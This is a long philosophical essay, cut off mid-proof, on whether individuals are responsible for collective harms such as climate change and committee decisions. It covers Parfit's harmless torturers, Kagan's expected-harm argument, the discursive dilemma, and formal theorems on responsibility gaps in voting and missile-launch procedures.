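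He rejects a principle that forbids joining a group whose actions together do harm. If everyone at an airport is talking so loudly that some passengers miss their flights, he thinks it is not wrong for one more person to talk loudly, since the others will do so anyway. He also rejects the test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. It would be disastrous if nobody had children, but a person who has none does nothing wrong.

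As Almassi explains, Sinnott-Armstrong accepts the science of climate change and claims only that we don't *know* the drive is wrong. He thinks that governments ought to deal with the problem, much as they ought to repair an unsafe bridge, and that individuals ought to press them to do it. But one letter to a politician seems to achieve as little as one cancelled drive, so an argument that excuses the driver may also excuse political inaction.

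### Beans and electric shocks

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover argued against treating very small effects as zero. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch. A week later they return, find 100 baked beans on each plate, and each take one bean from every plate. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover's explanation that the pleasure of a single bean is too slight to notice, so the bandits believe they have harmed nobody. But together they have eaten all 10,000 beans, and no villager has any lunch.

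Glover concluded that we should count each bandit's harm as a fraction of the total, a rule he called the *principle of divisibility*. Each bandit took 100 beans, or one lunch, just as in the first raid. *Making No Difference* (2021), another set of course notes, explains that the rule is for cases with a *discrimination threshold*, where each effect is too small to detect but the effects add up. An election instead has an *absolute threshold*, because once a candidate has a majority, further votes add nothing to the victory. Glover accepted that consequences cannot make an act wrong if the act has no effect at all.

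Derek Parfit's case of the harmless torturers, from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, has the same structure as the case of the bandits. As The New York Times retells it, Parfit first imagined a thousand torturers who each turn a dial a thousand times on their own victim. He then imagined each torturer turning the dial once on each of the thousand victims. Every victim still receives a thousand turns and ends up in agony, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

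Parfit concluded that an act which harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. *Parfit and Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette 1987) criticises his treatment of such sets. To exclude people who had nothing to do with the harm, Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently, an idea close to that of a minimal coalition. This works for the two snipers, who form one such group. But if 50 million drivers could have kept the climate safe by staying at home, many different groups of 50 million could have done so, and the definition doesn't determine whether a particular driver belongs to the group that did the harm.

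Parfit soon withdrew the principle in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, and argued that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He now held that each torturer's own act is wrong because it adds a tiny but real amount of pain to each of a thousand victims. He supported this with the case of a torturer's innocent nephew, who visits on a holiday when nobody else is working. His uncle offers him a go on the machine, and pressing the button would have the same tiny effect on each victim as on an ordinary day. Parfit thought it would be wrong for the nephew to press it. If the machine is already half on, it can't matter to the victims whether other torturers or a flash of lightning turned it on. By the same reasoning, the effect of a drive doesn't depend on whether the rest of the carbon dioxide came from cars or volcanoes.

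He also proposed that we correct our lack of sympathy for widely scattered victims by imagining the whole effect of an act falling on one person. In the bandits' case, that means imagining the first raid instead of the second.

### A small chance of a large harm

In another reply, Kagan (2011) concedes that most acts of this kind have no effect. He defends consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, by arguing that a few of the acts have very large effects and that nobody knows in advance which ones. Suppose a farm raises 100 more chickens for every 100 that shoppers buy. Ninety-nine purchases out of a hundred change nothing, but one leads the farm to raise another 100 birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many others have bought chickens has a 1/100 chance of making that purchase. The expected effect is therefore 1/100 × 100, or one chicken, which is also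 the average effect of a purchase.

If every *T* acts trigger a harm of size *H*, and an agent has no idea how near the next trigger is, the expected harm of one act is *H*/*T*. Suppose every ten million Sunday drives caused one more flood, and each flood left 50,000 people homeless. The expected harm of one drive would be 50,000/10,000,000 = 0.005 people made homeless, or one person for every 200 drives.

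The real figure is very uncertain. In 2011 the philosopher John Nolt estimated that the average American's lifetime emissions seriously harm one or two people. At that rate, a 25-mile drive that releases 14 kg of carbon dioxide would be expected to cause about six hours of serious harm to somebody. This is an average, though, and Parfit pointed out that one more act can have a larger or smaller effect than the average.

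Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that in real systems the expected effect of one purchase is often far smaller than the averaging argument suggests. He imagines a man who prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. Suppose he prints 20,000 shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print 25,000 only if sales passed 18,000. Because the unsold shirts act as a buffer, a customer who knows these figures can be almost certain that one more purchase will not affect how many shirts he prints. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected effect would be 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or 0.000005 shirts, rather than one shirt. If meat supply chains contain similar slack, someone who knows where it is can buy a chicken with almost no expected effect on the number of chickens.

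But shoppers rarely know this. A producer who bases next year's stock on this year's sales will also adjust the buffer whenever demand changes, so small changes in sales still affect production. *When is inefficacy objectionable* adds a better reply.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that a buffer can prevent a group's purchases, as well as an individual's, from affecting production. If a thousand new customers raise sales of T-shirts from 15,000 to 16,000, the man prints no more shirts, so the thousand customers together have as little effect as each of them. If enough new customers buy to bring sales near 18,000, and they have reason to expect this, each has a real chance of triggering the extra printing. In both cases, what each person should do fits what they should all do. The reply depends on what the customers expect, however. If each reasonably but wrongly believes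 that few others will buy, they may together cause the extra printing although nobody was at fault.

A buffer is also a poor model of the atmosphere. The man with the T-shirts decides when to print more, but nobody maintains spare capacity in the atmosphere for unexpected drives. A drive adds carbon dioxide to the air no matter how many other people are driving.

Kagan's reply can therefore give the driver a reason to stay at home, and make the drive wrong if the expected harm outweighs the fun. It is much less help in deciding who is responsible once a flood has happened. If exactly ten million people drive in the example, the flood would not have happened had any one of them stayed at home, so each is a but-for cause of all the homelessness. If one more person drives, no driver is a but-for cause, even though each took the same risk. Whether the flood depended on any of them is a matter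 of luck.

### Effects that nobody can feel

Kagan's reply needs a point at which one more act makes a large difference, and the case of the harmless torturers doesn't obviously have one. Parfit used another example to separate cases with a threshold from cases in which every act has the same small effect. Wounded men lie thirsty in the desert, and helpers can each pour a pint of water into a cart. Someone will then drive the cart to the men and share the water equally. Another pint gives every man one more drop if the cart has room, but only makes it overflow if it is already full. On Parfit's view, a helper has a good reason to add water in the first case and no reason to in the second.

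But perhaps one more drop of water doesn't ease a man's thirst at all, and one more turn of a dial doesn't worsen a victim's pain. If pain is only what the victim feels, an increase he can't feel may not be an increase. Then none of the thousand turns makes the pain worse, yet by the end the victim is in agony. This is a version of the ancient paradox of the heap, in which no single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap.

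Kagan thinks every such case must include a triggering act, since a thousand turns that each made no difference could not add up to agony. An opponent will say that "agony", like "heap", has no exact boundary, so no turn has any chance of crossing it. Both sides should at least distinguish a boundary that nobody can find from one that doesn't exist. Whether a fish population recovers from overfishing may depend on weather and luck, so nobody could say beforehand how many fish are too many to catch. But in the conditions that actually occur, there can still be an exact number beyond which the population won't recover.

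Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (2018) defends the joyride by arguing that climate harm is more like the heap. Vance (2025) reports their claim that dangerous climate change is *emergent*, meaning that it belongs to the whole and is not a sum of small parts. A pool of oil is slimy even though no molecule in it is slightly slimy, and plucking one hair makes no difference to whether a person is bald. They hold that a molecule of greenhouse gas likewise causes no part of a dangerous climate impact.

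The torturers are a misleading model of climate change. A molecule of carbon dioxide absorbs and re-emits heat whether or not there are others around it, so the warming from a billion tonnes comes from very many small effects of the same kind. It may be vague when warming becomes "dangerous", but many of the harms are not vague. During a flood, for example, the water either rises above a family's doorstep or it doesn't. Climate change therefore seems to combine a gradual cause with many thresholds.

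### Helping without making a difference

The philosopher Julia Nefsky thinks that the whole search for a difference is unnecessary. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an act can help to bring something about without making a difference to it, as long as the contribution is not superfluous. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, states her account exactly. An act of some type X can help to bring about an outcome Y if and only if, when the agent acts:

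- it is possible that Y will fail to occur, at least in part because there are too few acts of type X;
- it is possible that Y will occur, at least in part because there are enough of them.

As long as warming of 3 °C could still happen or be avoided, and the amount of fuel people burn will help determine which, a drive can help to bring it about. This gives the driver a reason not to go. If a rise of 1.5 °C is already inevitable, the drive is superfluous to that outcome, but it can still help to bring about a greater rise.

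Neither condition mentions how the particular act is connected to the outcome. Suppose an election is still open and someone posts a ballot that gets lost in the mail. Posting ballots is the type of act that will decide the election, and both results are possible, but that ballot does not help anyone win. Gunnemyr also thinks that the account has counterexamples and needs a greater focus on causation. Asker goes further and argues that the account fails by Nefsky's own standards for a general solution.

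Someone might also object to the drive regardless of its effects, on the grounds that the driver takes part in a harmful practice or uses more than a fair share of what the atmosphere can absorb. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, accepts that such considerations can matter, but only in addition to an explanation of how the individual act could help. She is surely right about people whose only concern is to protect the victims, since refusing to take part would be no comfort to the victims if it could do nothing for them.

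As with the two safety buttons, Gunnemyr looks instead at how close an act brings the outcome. He thinks the no-difference argument fails on both of its readings. If the claim is that the drive makes no difference at all, it is false, because the drive brings a bad outcome closer. If the claim is only that the harm will occur anyway, the argument depends on the mistaken assumption that a cause must change *whether* its effect occurs.

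If 50 shortcuts across a lawn are enough to ruin it and 60 people cross, eleven of them would have had to stay off to save it. If one does, only ten more need to, so that person has brought a good outcome nearer although the lawn is still ruined. Chockler and Halpern base their degree of responsibility on this kind of distance. In Gunnemyr's terms, people have a reason to make a good outcome more secure, provided that both the good outcome and the bad one are relevant possibilities. The driver has such a reason too. But it may be a very weak reason when safety is still millions of steps away, and this way of counting does not show how much fun the driver ought to give up for one step.

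### The overgrazed pasture

Braham and van Hees apply their theory to herders who share a pasture, and their conclusion is much stronger than that each herder had a reason to hold back. They conclude that every herder whose grazing was a cause is responsible for the ruin of the pasture, given two assumptions:

- each herder does best by grazing the whole herd, whatever the others do;
- each herder had some reasonable way of holding back that would have stopped him from being a cause of the ruin.

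Suppose there are ten herders with ten cows each, and 65 cows are enough to ruin the pasture. All ten herders bring all their cows. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Any seven herders bring 70 cows, which guarantees the ruin. Any six bring only 60, which does not.
2. Each member of such a group of seven is therefore a NESS cause, and every herder belongs to at least one such group.
3. The only feasible combination of the others' choices is that they all graze their whole herds, so bringing ten cows has an avoidance potential of 0.
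4. A herder who had kept all his cows at home would not have been a cause, so that option has an avoidance potential of 1.
5. If it was a reasonable option, he is responsible for the ruin. The same is true of the other nine.

A herder whose family would starve without the grazing has an excuse, because nobody can reasonably demand that he keep every cow at home. Braham and van Hees assume only that some form of restraint is reasonable.

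That restraint must also stop him from being a cause, and partial restraint may not be enough. Suppose a herder brings five cows instead of ten. He and six others who bring ten each still bring 65, which guarantees the ruin, while the 60 cows of the other six do not. He would therefore still be a cause, and halving his herd has no higher avoidance potential than bringing all of it. Someone who could reasonably have kept half the herd at home, but not all of it, escapes responsibility even if he brought all ten cows.

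The problem is worse for greenhouse gases, because people's emissions vary so much in size that almost any amount, however small, would complete some set of emissions just large enough to pass a given threshold. A person could avoid being a cause only by emitting nothing, which nobody can reasonably demand. So if the game covers everything people emit, then under the theory even people who fly every week are not responsible. The Sunday driver can be held responsible only in a game where whether to take the drive is the only choice and the driver's other emissions are part of the background. The verdict depends on what the game leaves out, as it does for the lorry driver at the yellow light.

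### The whole harm or a small part of it

Braham and van Hees hold each herder responsible for the ruin of the whole pasture, though they do not say how responsible each one is. It is harder to accept that a Sunday driver is responsible for the whole harm of climate change. One alternative is to hold the driver responsible only for a contribution. Katz defends a similar view about shoppers, arguing that a purchase contributes causally to a harm even when it makes no difference because so many other purchases also contribute. The shopper can then be complicit in the harm, though Katz acknowledges that it is unclear how much such a small contribution should matter.

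Gunnemyr ties blame to not caring enough and counts a single drive as one of the many causes of climate change. On his view, a driver who knows about the harm and drives anyway out of indifference can be to blame for climate change itself, along with a vast number of other people. The driver on the way to the hospital, who shows no such indifference, is not to blame. This view is easier to accept if one distinguishes being to blame for an enormous harm from deserving an enormous amount of blame.

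Parfit draws that distinction too, since he agrees with Zimmerman that there is no fixed quantity of blame to share out. He thinks blame depends on what people intended and tried to do, not on how much harm luck allowed them to cause. The torturers' acts are just as wrong after the change to the machines as before it. But it takes less brutality to turn a dial once on each of a thousand people than to turn it a thousand times on one, so Parfit thinks the torturers may deserve less blame than before. By the same reasoning, even if the drive does six hours of serious harm, the driver may deserve much less blame than someone who would do the same harm to a person they could see.

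## A hiring committee whose members each voted no on something

A single drive seems too small to matter to the climate, whereas each vote in a committee of three can decide the result. Some philosophers still think it is possible that no member is responsible for that result. Their main example is the *discursive dilemma*, in which majority votes on several questions lead to a conclusion that most or even all members reject. Duijf and Van De Putte (2022), in *The problem of no hands*, give a version about an academic job. Three people judge whether a candidate is a good researcher, whether she is a good teacher, and whether she will fulfil her administrative duties. The committee invites her to an interview if and only if a majority votes yes on each criterion.

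| | Research | Teaching | Administration | Own view: invite her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | no | yes | yes | no |
| **B** | yes | no | yes | no |
| **C** | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every member would turn her down, and the committee invites her. Suppose that this was a mistake.

No member is responsible under either of the logicians' definitions. No member's votes guaranteed the invitation, and no member could have voted in a way that was sure to prevent it, because two members who vote yes on every criterion are enough to pass it. But each criterion passed by two votes to one, so any member could have stopped the invitation by changing a single yes to a no. That makes each member a but-for cause of the invitation, with a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, so none of them can offer the excuse that their votes made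 no difference.

### The problem of no hands

Philip Pettit based the problem of no hands on a case of this kind in his 2007 paper *Responsibility Incorporated*. Because all the members opposed the conclusion, he thought none of them could be held responsible for it. But the invitation came from the committee's normal way of making decisions, and if the decision was bad, someone should answer for it. Pettit holds the group itself responsible.

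David Copp had argued for a similar conclusion in 2006. According to *The argument from normative autonomy for collective agents* (2007), he starts from the blame and obligations that people correctly assign to groups, and concludes that we can make sense of these only if we count some groups as genuine agents. An individualist can start instead from the premise that groups are not agents, and conclude that people who blame a group when no member deserves blame are making a mistake.

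*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) describes a court with the same pattern of votes as the committee. Three judges must decide whether a defendant did something, whether a contract prohibited it and whether the contract was valid. Each judge says no to a different question and so thinks the defendant isn't liable, but each question gets a majority of yes votes. If the court also took a majority vote on liability, it would accept every premise and reject the conclusion that follows from them. It can avoid this by voting only on the premises and deriving the verdict from them. In general, a democratic group that wants consistent views on connected questions must sometimes depart from what most of its members think, and it may adopt a view that none of them holds.

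### When a group can answer for itself

A rock that falls on someone is not responsible for the injury, so Pettit needs to show that groups are the right kind of thing to blame. In 2007 he required an agent to face a choice that matters morally, to be able to judge the options, and to be able to act on that judgement. He and List adapted these conditions in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, and List now states them as follows:

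- Moral agency: the group acts on beliefs and goals, can judge its choices right or wrong, and can let those judgements guide it.
- Relevant information: it has the information it needs to judge its choices, or can reasonably get it.
- Free choice: it has the freedom and control that the choices require.

Acting on beliefs and goals is a low standard. Even a thermostat arguably meets it, since it measures the temperature and turns the heating on or off to reach a target. Judging right and wrong is much harder, but List sees no reason why a company could not have procedures for it. He suggests the law could refuse an operating licence to any powerful organisation that lacked them. A crowd of strangers would probably fail all three conditions.

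The philosopher Anthony Quinton objected in 1975 that people who ascribe a belief to a group are speaking metaphorically about its members. On his view, "the working class is determined to resist this law" means only that most workers are. The hiring committee is a counterexample, because "the committee thinks she deserves an interview" can't be shorthand for what the members think when none of them thinks so. But this doesn't prove that the committee is an agent. We can also say that the average family has 1.8 children, although no family does, without treating the average family as an additional family.

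List argues that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and that this gives us some reason to believe they are agents. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn a similar idea into a formal test. A group counts as a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. They use the test to measure how far different voting mechanisms turn voters into a single agent. They worry that several simple AI systems might combine into an agent with goals that none of them has. A group could pass the test and still be unable to tell right from wrong, so passing would not be enough to make it responsible.

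An individualist may grant that groups are agents and still object that a group acts only through its members, so its responsibility must reduce to theirs. In reply, List compares the group to a person, whose actions depend entirely on muscles and brain tissue but still belong to the person. The comparison helps show whose action it was, but it does much less to clear the members of responsibility because, unlike muscles, they can know what they are taking part in and can refuse.

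In 1970 Virginia Held made the more modest claim that an organised group's responsibility, unlike a random crowd's, need not pass to every member, because the group consists of its members together with a method of deciding. But if the method is at fault, we can ask who chose it. List accepts that individuals can be responsible for designing a group's procedures, authorising what it does or carrying out its decisions. So whoever adopted the hiring rule may share the blame for the invitation, unless the rule was sensible and just happened to give a bad result.

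The 1987 sinking of the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed almost two hundred people, is a different kind of case. An inquiry found the operating company sloppy at every level, but nobody's legal responsibility seemed to match the harm. Pettit and List think we can make up this shortfall by blaming the company. Calling it a shortfall assumes that the harm calls for a certain amount of responsibility and that the members' shares should add up to it. Zimmerman and Parfit reject that assumption. If they are right, the company's employees may each be to blame for the disaster even if each was only a little careless, though perhaps none deserves severe blame.

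List himself warns against one quick argument for group responsibility. Even if blaming only individuals would leave undesirable gaps in responsibility, it doesn't follow that groups are responsible. He imagines a stampede in a town centre when crowds of pedestrians unforeseeably converge. Nobody did anything wrong, and it would be silly to blame the pedestrians as a group. List also rejects the fear that blaming companies means granting them rights such as free speech. He thinks that only beings that can have experiences have rights for their own sake, and that companies can't have experiences, so they should have only those rights that serve people's interests.

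In *The Logic of Responsibility Voids* (2022), Duijf observes that philosophers often argue that responsibility gaps justify a notion of collective responsibility that does not reduce to individual responsibility. An individualist can therefore resist this argument by showing that the alleged gaps do not exist.

### Voting no on everything

Braham and van Hees tried to do this for the discursive dilemma in 2011. Member A could have voted no on all three criteria. Of A's possible votes, that one had the highest avoidance potential, meaning the best chance of not making A a cause of the invitation. None of the three members voted that way, so all three are responsible, as long as the alternative was reasonable.

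But A believes the candidate is a good teacher who will do her administrative work, and would have had to say the opposite. Braham and van Hees consider strategic voting in a committee acceptable. They call Pettit's gap a *normative void* because it arises only if some moral rule forbids members to vote against their real opinions.

Whether such a rule applies depends on the committee. It is normal for a politician to vote against one part of a bill to defeat the rest. But a judge deciding whether a contract was valid is reporting a finding, and it would be outrageous to demand a false report so that the right side wins. The hiring committee seems more like a court, since its members are supposed to give their honest opinion of the candidate's work.

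Strategic voting would also defeat the purpose of the procedure. A member who favours an invitation already votes yes on everything. If each member who opposes the invitation votes no on everything, the committee is in effect voting on the invitation. In the example, the committee would also record that the candidate is a bad researcher, a bad teacher and a bad administrator, although two of the three members disagree with each judgement.

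A defender of Braham and van Hees could instead ask a member to point out, before anyone votes, that the rule may lead to an invitation nobody supports, and to propose a final vote on the candidate as a whole. This is easier and requires no dishonesty, so a member who foresaw the problem and kept quiet would have a much weaker excuse. The game form doesn't include this action, just as the simplest model of the subway car didn't include a way for the passengers to speak up.

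Braham and van Hees mention a second kind of gap, the *epistemic void*, which arises when each person has a justified but false belief about what the others might do. They think the conditions for it are too peculiar to cause much concern in committees, but they now accept that these arguments don't carry over to other settings. The two friends who forgot to agree on a meeting place were only inconvenienced, but the economist Samuel Bowles describes a coordination failure among Indian sharecroppers that he considers one source of their poverty.

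### The vote that best avoids a decision

Duijf and Van De Putte allow for the sake of argument that any vote is reasonable, sincere or not, and ask whether gaps can still occur. They assume that members know the procedure but have no idea how the others will vote, so that they can't even assign probabilities. Since avoidance potential is a sum of probabilities, they need another way to compare votes, and they adapt one from John Horty's 2001 theory of obligation:

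- One vote *weakly dominates* another for avoiding a decision if it avoids the decision whenever the other vote would, and also in at least one case where the other vote would not.
- A vote *maximally avoids* a decision if no available vote weakly dominates it.
- A member is responsible for a decision if the group made it and the member's vote did not maximally avoid it.

A responsibility gap is then a decision that a group makes although every member's vote maximally avoided it. The hiring rule can never produce one:

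1. Changing an answer from yes to no can't bring about an invitation. Saying no to everything therefore avoids the invitation whenever any other vote would.
2. Take any vote that contains a yes, for instance on teaching. If the other two members disagree about teaching and both say yes on research and administration, this vote leads to an invitation, while saying no to everything prevents it.
3. So saying no to everything weakly dominates every other vote, and is the only vote that maximally avoids the invitation.
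4. If the committee invites the candidate, each criterion got at least two yes votes. At least two members therefore said yes to something, and they are responsible.

In the original example, all three members said yes to something, so all three are responsible. If the committee wrongly turns a good candidate away, the same reasoning applies with yes and no swapped, and at least two members are again responsible. The definition also works when the vote is unanimous. If all three say yes to everything, no member could have changed the result alone, but each could have cast a safer vote.

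Unlike Braham and van Hees, Duijf and Van De Putte do not separately require that a responsible member be a cause, which leads to some harsh verdicts. Suppose B and C say yes to everything, while A says yes on research and no on the other two criteria. B and C together guarantee the invitation, and no group that guarantees it depends on A's vote, so A is not a NESS cause. But A could have said no on research as well, so A still counts as responsible. A opposed the candidate on two of the three criteria and had no effect on the outcome, so it is hard to see what A did wrong.

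### Three experts on farming

Duijf and Van De Putte find a gap in a committee of three experts who decide whether a government should adopt an agricultural policy. The experts answer three questions by majority vote:

- Will the policy create significant inequalities among farmers?
- Will it generate a surplus of food?
- Does society need such a surplus?

The committee adopts the policy if the first answer is no and the other two answers match, because a surplus is good if society needs one and bad if it doesn't.

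Suppose all three experts expect no inequality, expect a surplus and think that society doesn't need it. The committee rejects the policy, and the rejection turns out to be a mistake. An expert is responsible for it only if some other vote weakly dominated the one the expert cast. Any other vote would have changed at least one of the three answers, and for each change there is a case in which it would have done harm:

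- *The expert says there will be no surplus.* Suppose the other two disagree about the surplus, but both think society needs one and neither expects inequality. With the expert's actual vote, the majority finds that there will be a surplus and that society needs it, so the committee adopts the policy. With the changed vote, the majority finds a need and no surplus, so the committee rejects it.
- *The expert says society needs a surplus.* Suppose the other two disagree about the need, but neither expects a surplus or inequality. With the actual vote, the majority finds neither a surplus nor a need for one, and the committee adopts the policy. With the changed vote, the majority finds a need that the policy won't meet.
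- *The expert says there will be inequality.* Suppose the other two disagree about inequality and both think there will be neither a surplus nor a need for one. The actual vote leads the committee to adopt the policy, and the changed vote leads it to reject the policy.

Each of the seven other possible votes would therefore have done worse than the actual one in some case, so none weakly dominates it. Every expert maximally avoided the rejection, so nobody is responsible for it.

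This gap is the opposite of Pettit's. The members of the hiring committee all held opinions that counted against the invitation, whereas each expert's answers support the rejection. Someone who holds people responsible for decisions they support will find a gap in the hiring committee and none among the experts. Under Duijf and Van De Putte's definition, there is a gap among the experts and none in the hiring committee. The definition gives no weight to what members believe. That is a serious omission here, because an expert who thought the policy was a bad idea and helped defeat it has little reason to complain about being blamed for its defeat.

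The verdict also depends on how little the experts know about one another. Suppose each was certain that the other two would vote as they did. No expert could then have saved the policy alone, but each could have avoided being a NESS cause of the rejection by giving the opposite answer to all three questions. On Braham and van Hees's theory, all three would be responsible if one could reasonably ask them to give three answers they believed to be false, which few people would ask.

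### When every criterion counts in one direction

The two committees differ in how their criteria work. A yes on teaching can only help the candidate. A surplus counts in favour of the policy if society needs one and against it if society doesn't. A rule is *monotonic* with respect to a decision if no criterion ever switches sides in this way, so that a yes on a given criterion never favours the decision in one case and opposes it in another. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that a rule that is monotonic with respect to a decision never leaves a gap for that decision. The main steps are these:

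1. Under such a rule, every criterion that matters has a right answer for avoiding the decision. A vote maximally avoids the decision if and only if it gives all the right answers.
2. If every member casts such a vote, the group's answers are all right too.
3. Suppose the group nevertheless made the decision. Changing any of the right answers could only favour the decision further, so every combination of answers would lead to it.
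4. But the rule must allow at least one other decision, so this is impossible. Whenever the group makes the decision, at least one member failed to avoid it maximally and is responsible.

The theorem applies to groups of three or more with any number of criteria, and different criteria may require different numbers of votes. It does not cover a group that must be unanimous on some criterion, because one member could then settle that criterion alone. It also applies only when members vote without seeing one another's votes, so procedures in which people act in turn need separate theorems. A stronger result holds for simple majority voting. If a rule never leaves a gap for a decision, a majority of the members is responsible whenever the group makes that decision.

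A rule can avoid gaps without being monotonic. For example, the farming committee leaves no gap when it adopts the policy. Inequality always counts against adoption, so an expert maximally avoids adoption only by predicting inequality, and the committee can adopt the policy only if at least two experts predicted no inequality.

Many ordinary rules stop being monotonic once they include a middle option. Suppose the hiring committee invites candidates who meet all three criteria, rejects those who meet none and discusses the rest at a meeting. One more yes can move a candidate from rejection to discussion or from discussion to an invitation. Neither yes nor no on any criterion is always the better vote for avoiding discussion, so every vote counts as maximally avoiding it, and no member is responsible for putting a candidate on the agenda. This holds even if all three members give her the same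 two yeses and one no, though it would be a poor excuse for a committee that put off every difficult decision.

### Responsible for different things

When a group chooses among three or more options, different people may be responsible for different things, even if somebody is always responsible. Braham and van Hees call this the *fragmentation* of responsibility. They imagine an economics department choosing between Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chair breaks it in favour of Ben.

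Who is responsible depends on how one describes the result:

| | "They hired a social choice theorist" | "They hired a man" |
|---|---|---|
| **Chair, who voted for Ben** | responsible | responsible |
| **Member who voted for Alice** | responsible | not responsible |
| **Member who voted for Charlie** | not responsible | responsible |

The member who voted for Alice helped create the tie and so contributed to Ben's appointment. That member could have voted for Charlie, which was less likely to lead to the hiring of a social choice theorist, and is therefore responsible for the committee hiring one. But the member is not responsible for the hiring of a man, because no other vote was less likely to lead to it. By the same reasoning, the member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist.

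Braham and van Hees prove that fragmentation is the price of avoiding gaps. Their theorem concerns procedures with at least three possible outcomes, and it says that no such procedure has all three of these properties:

- *Non-dictatorship*: no one person can force whichever outcome they like.
- *Completeness*: for every feature of every outcome that occurs, at least one person is responsible.
- *Uniformity*: everyone who is responsible for some feature of an outcome is responsible for the same features as everyone else who is.

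So if nobody is a dictator and there are never gaps, members must sometimes be responsible for different features. The theorem doesn't apply to the original hiring committee, which can only invite the candidate or not, because with two possible outcomes there is just one feature to be responsible for.

The theorem shows that a gap or fragmentation is possible, but not how often either will happen. Suppose three people each name *x*, *y* or *z*. The result is *x* if anyone names it, *y* if anyone names *y* and no one names *x*, and *z* only if all three name it. If each is sure that the others will name *z*, and all three do, there is neither a gap nor fragmentation. But if one person names *x* instead, that person is responsible for every feature of the result, while the other two are responsible only for the fact that *y* lost.

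It also counts any set of outcomes as a feature, however trivial, so "they hired someone bald" has the same status as "they hired a man". Perhaps some procedures leave gaps only for features nobody cares about. Braham and van Hees think this is unlikely because their proof doesn't use every feature, but they haven't shown which ones are needed.

They would rather accept fragmentation than gaps or a dictator. That seems an easy choice for the economics department, since the table accurately describes what each person did. But they see drawbacks. Nobody can say whether Charlie's supporter is less responsible than the chair without first deciding how much each feature matters, and people who want to escape blame will dispute the answer. It may also seem unfair that members with the same voting power are responsible for different things.

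Their last example is the American presidential election of 2000. George W. Bush won Florida and New Hampshire, although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together had a majority of the vote in each state. Under their theory, people in those states who voted for Nader are responsible for Bush's victory, because they contributed to it and a vote for Gore would have been less likely to do so. People who voted for Gore are not responsible for Bush's victory, because theirs was the best vote for avoiding it, but they are responsible for Nader's defeat. A Nader supporter could therefore avoid responsibility for Bush's victory only by becoming responsible for Nader's defeat.

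## A missile launch that needs two keys and a bill that is vetoed

The voters in Florida each acted once, without knowing how the others would vote. Many other decisions go through several stages, and the people involved can see what has already happened. If such a decision has only two possible outcomes, fragmentation is not a concern, and a designer can pursue the simpler goal of writing rules that make at least one agent, and ideally only one, responsible whatever happens.

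Naumov and Tao begin with the launch of American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. Only the president can authorise a launch. Two officers at the launch site must then turn two keys simultaneously, and the keys are 12 feet apart so that neither officer can turn both. (A second launch site must do the same, but this doesn't affect who is responsible.) As a tree, the procedure looks like this:

```
u1: the president decides
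├── refuses ──────> v1: no launch
└── authorises ───> u2: officers A and B decide simultaneously
                    ├── at least one key unturned ──> v2: no launch
                    └── both keys turned ───────────> v3: launch
```

### Forcing an outcome

An agent can *force* an outcome from a point in the tree if it has a strategy that produces the outcome from there whatever the others do. Naumov and Tao define this by backward induction, which means starting at the ends of the tree and working back:

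1. At an end point, every agent can trivially force the outcome that has occurred there.
2. At an earlier point, an agent can force an outcome if one of its actions leads only to points from which it can force that outcome.

At *u*₂, officer A can force "no launch" by not turning the key, which leads only to *v*₂. A can also force "no launch" from *u*₁, because the president's choice there leads to *v*₁ or *u*₂, and A can force it from both. The same is true of officer B. The president can force "no launch" from *u*₁ by refusing, but has no influence at *u*₂. Nobody can force a launch alone from either point.

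In a tree, an agent is counterfactually responsible if it could have forced the other outcome at some point on the path actually taken. If the president authorises a launch and both officers turn their keys, all three are responsible, since each of them could have stopped it.

But nobody is ever responsible for a failure to launch. Suppose an enemy attacks with nuclear weapons and the president does not authorise a retaliatory strike. The president could not have guaranteed one, because either officer might have refused to turn a key. If the president authorises it and only officer A refuses, A isn't responsible either, because B might have refused too. The lone polluter has the same excuse. Naumov and Tao acknowledge that a president who refuses *sees to it* that there is no strike, but their theorem concerns only counterfactual responsibility.

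### Elected dictators

Naumov and Tao call an agent a *dictator* at a point if the agent can force either outcome from there. The launch procedure has no dictator at any point.

Gaps can still occur when there is a dictator somewhere in the tree. In one example, a Senate has two members who vote by paper ballot, and a vice president who breaks ties. If the senators disagree, the vice president can decide either way and is responsible for the result. If both vote no, the vice president has no say, and neither senator could have guaranteed a yes, so nobody is responsible.

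An *elected dictatorship* is a procedure in which every path passes a point where one agent alone can force either outcome. The agent may differ between paths and need not be elected. In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can settle a question or pass it to a committee of three, which takes a majority vote by paper ballot. The dean is a dictator at the start, and so is responsible even for the committee's decision. Naumov and Tao remark that administrators often delegate unpopular decisions to committees, but on this definition they remain responsible for them.

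Their theorem covers two-outcome procedures in which everyone knows all the earlier moves, though several agents may choose simultaneously. Such a procedure has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

One direction is easy. If a path passes a point with a dictator, that agent could have forced the outcome that did not occur, and is responsible. Naumov and Tao derive the other direction from more general results, but there is a short direct proof:

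1. If a procedure is not an elected dictatorship, some path has no dictator at any point. Follow this path to the first point from which anyone can force an outcome. (This may be the end of the path, in which case nobody is responsible and the proof is complete.)
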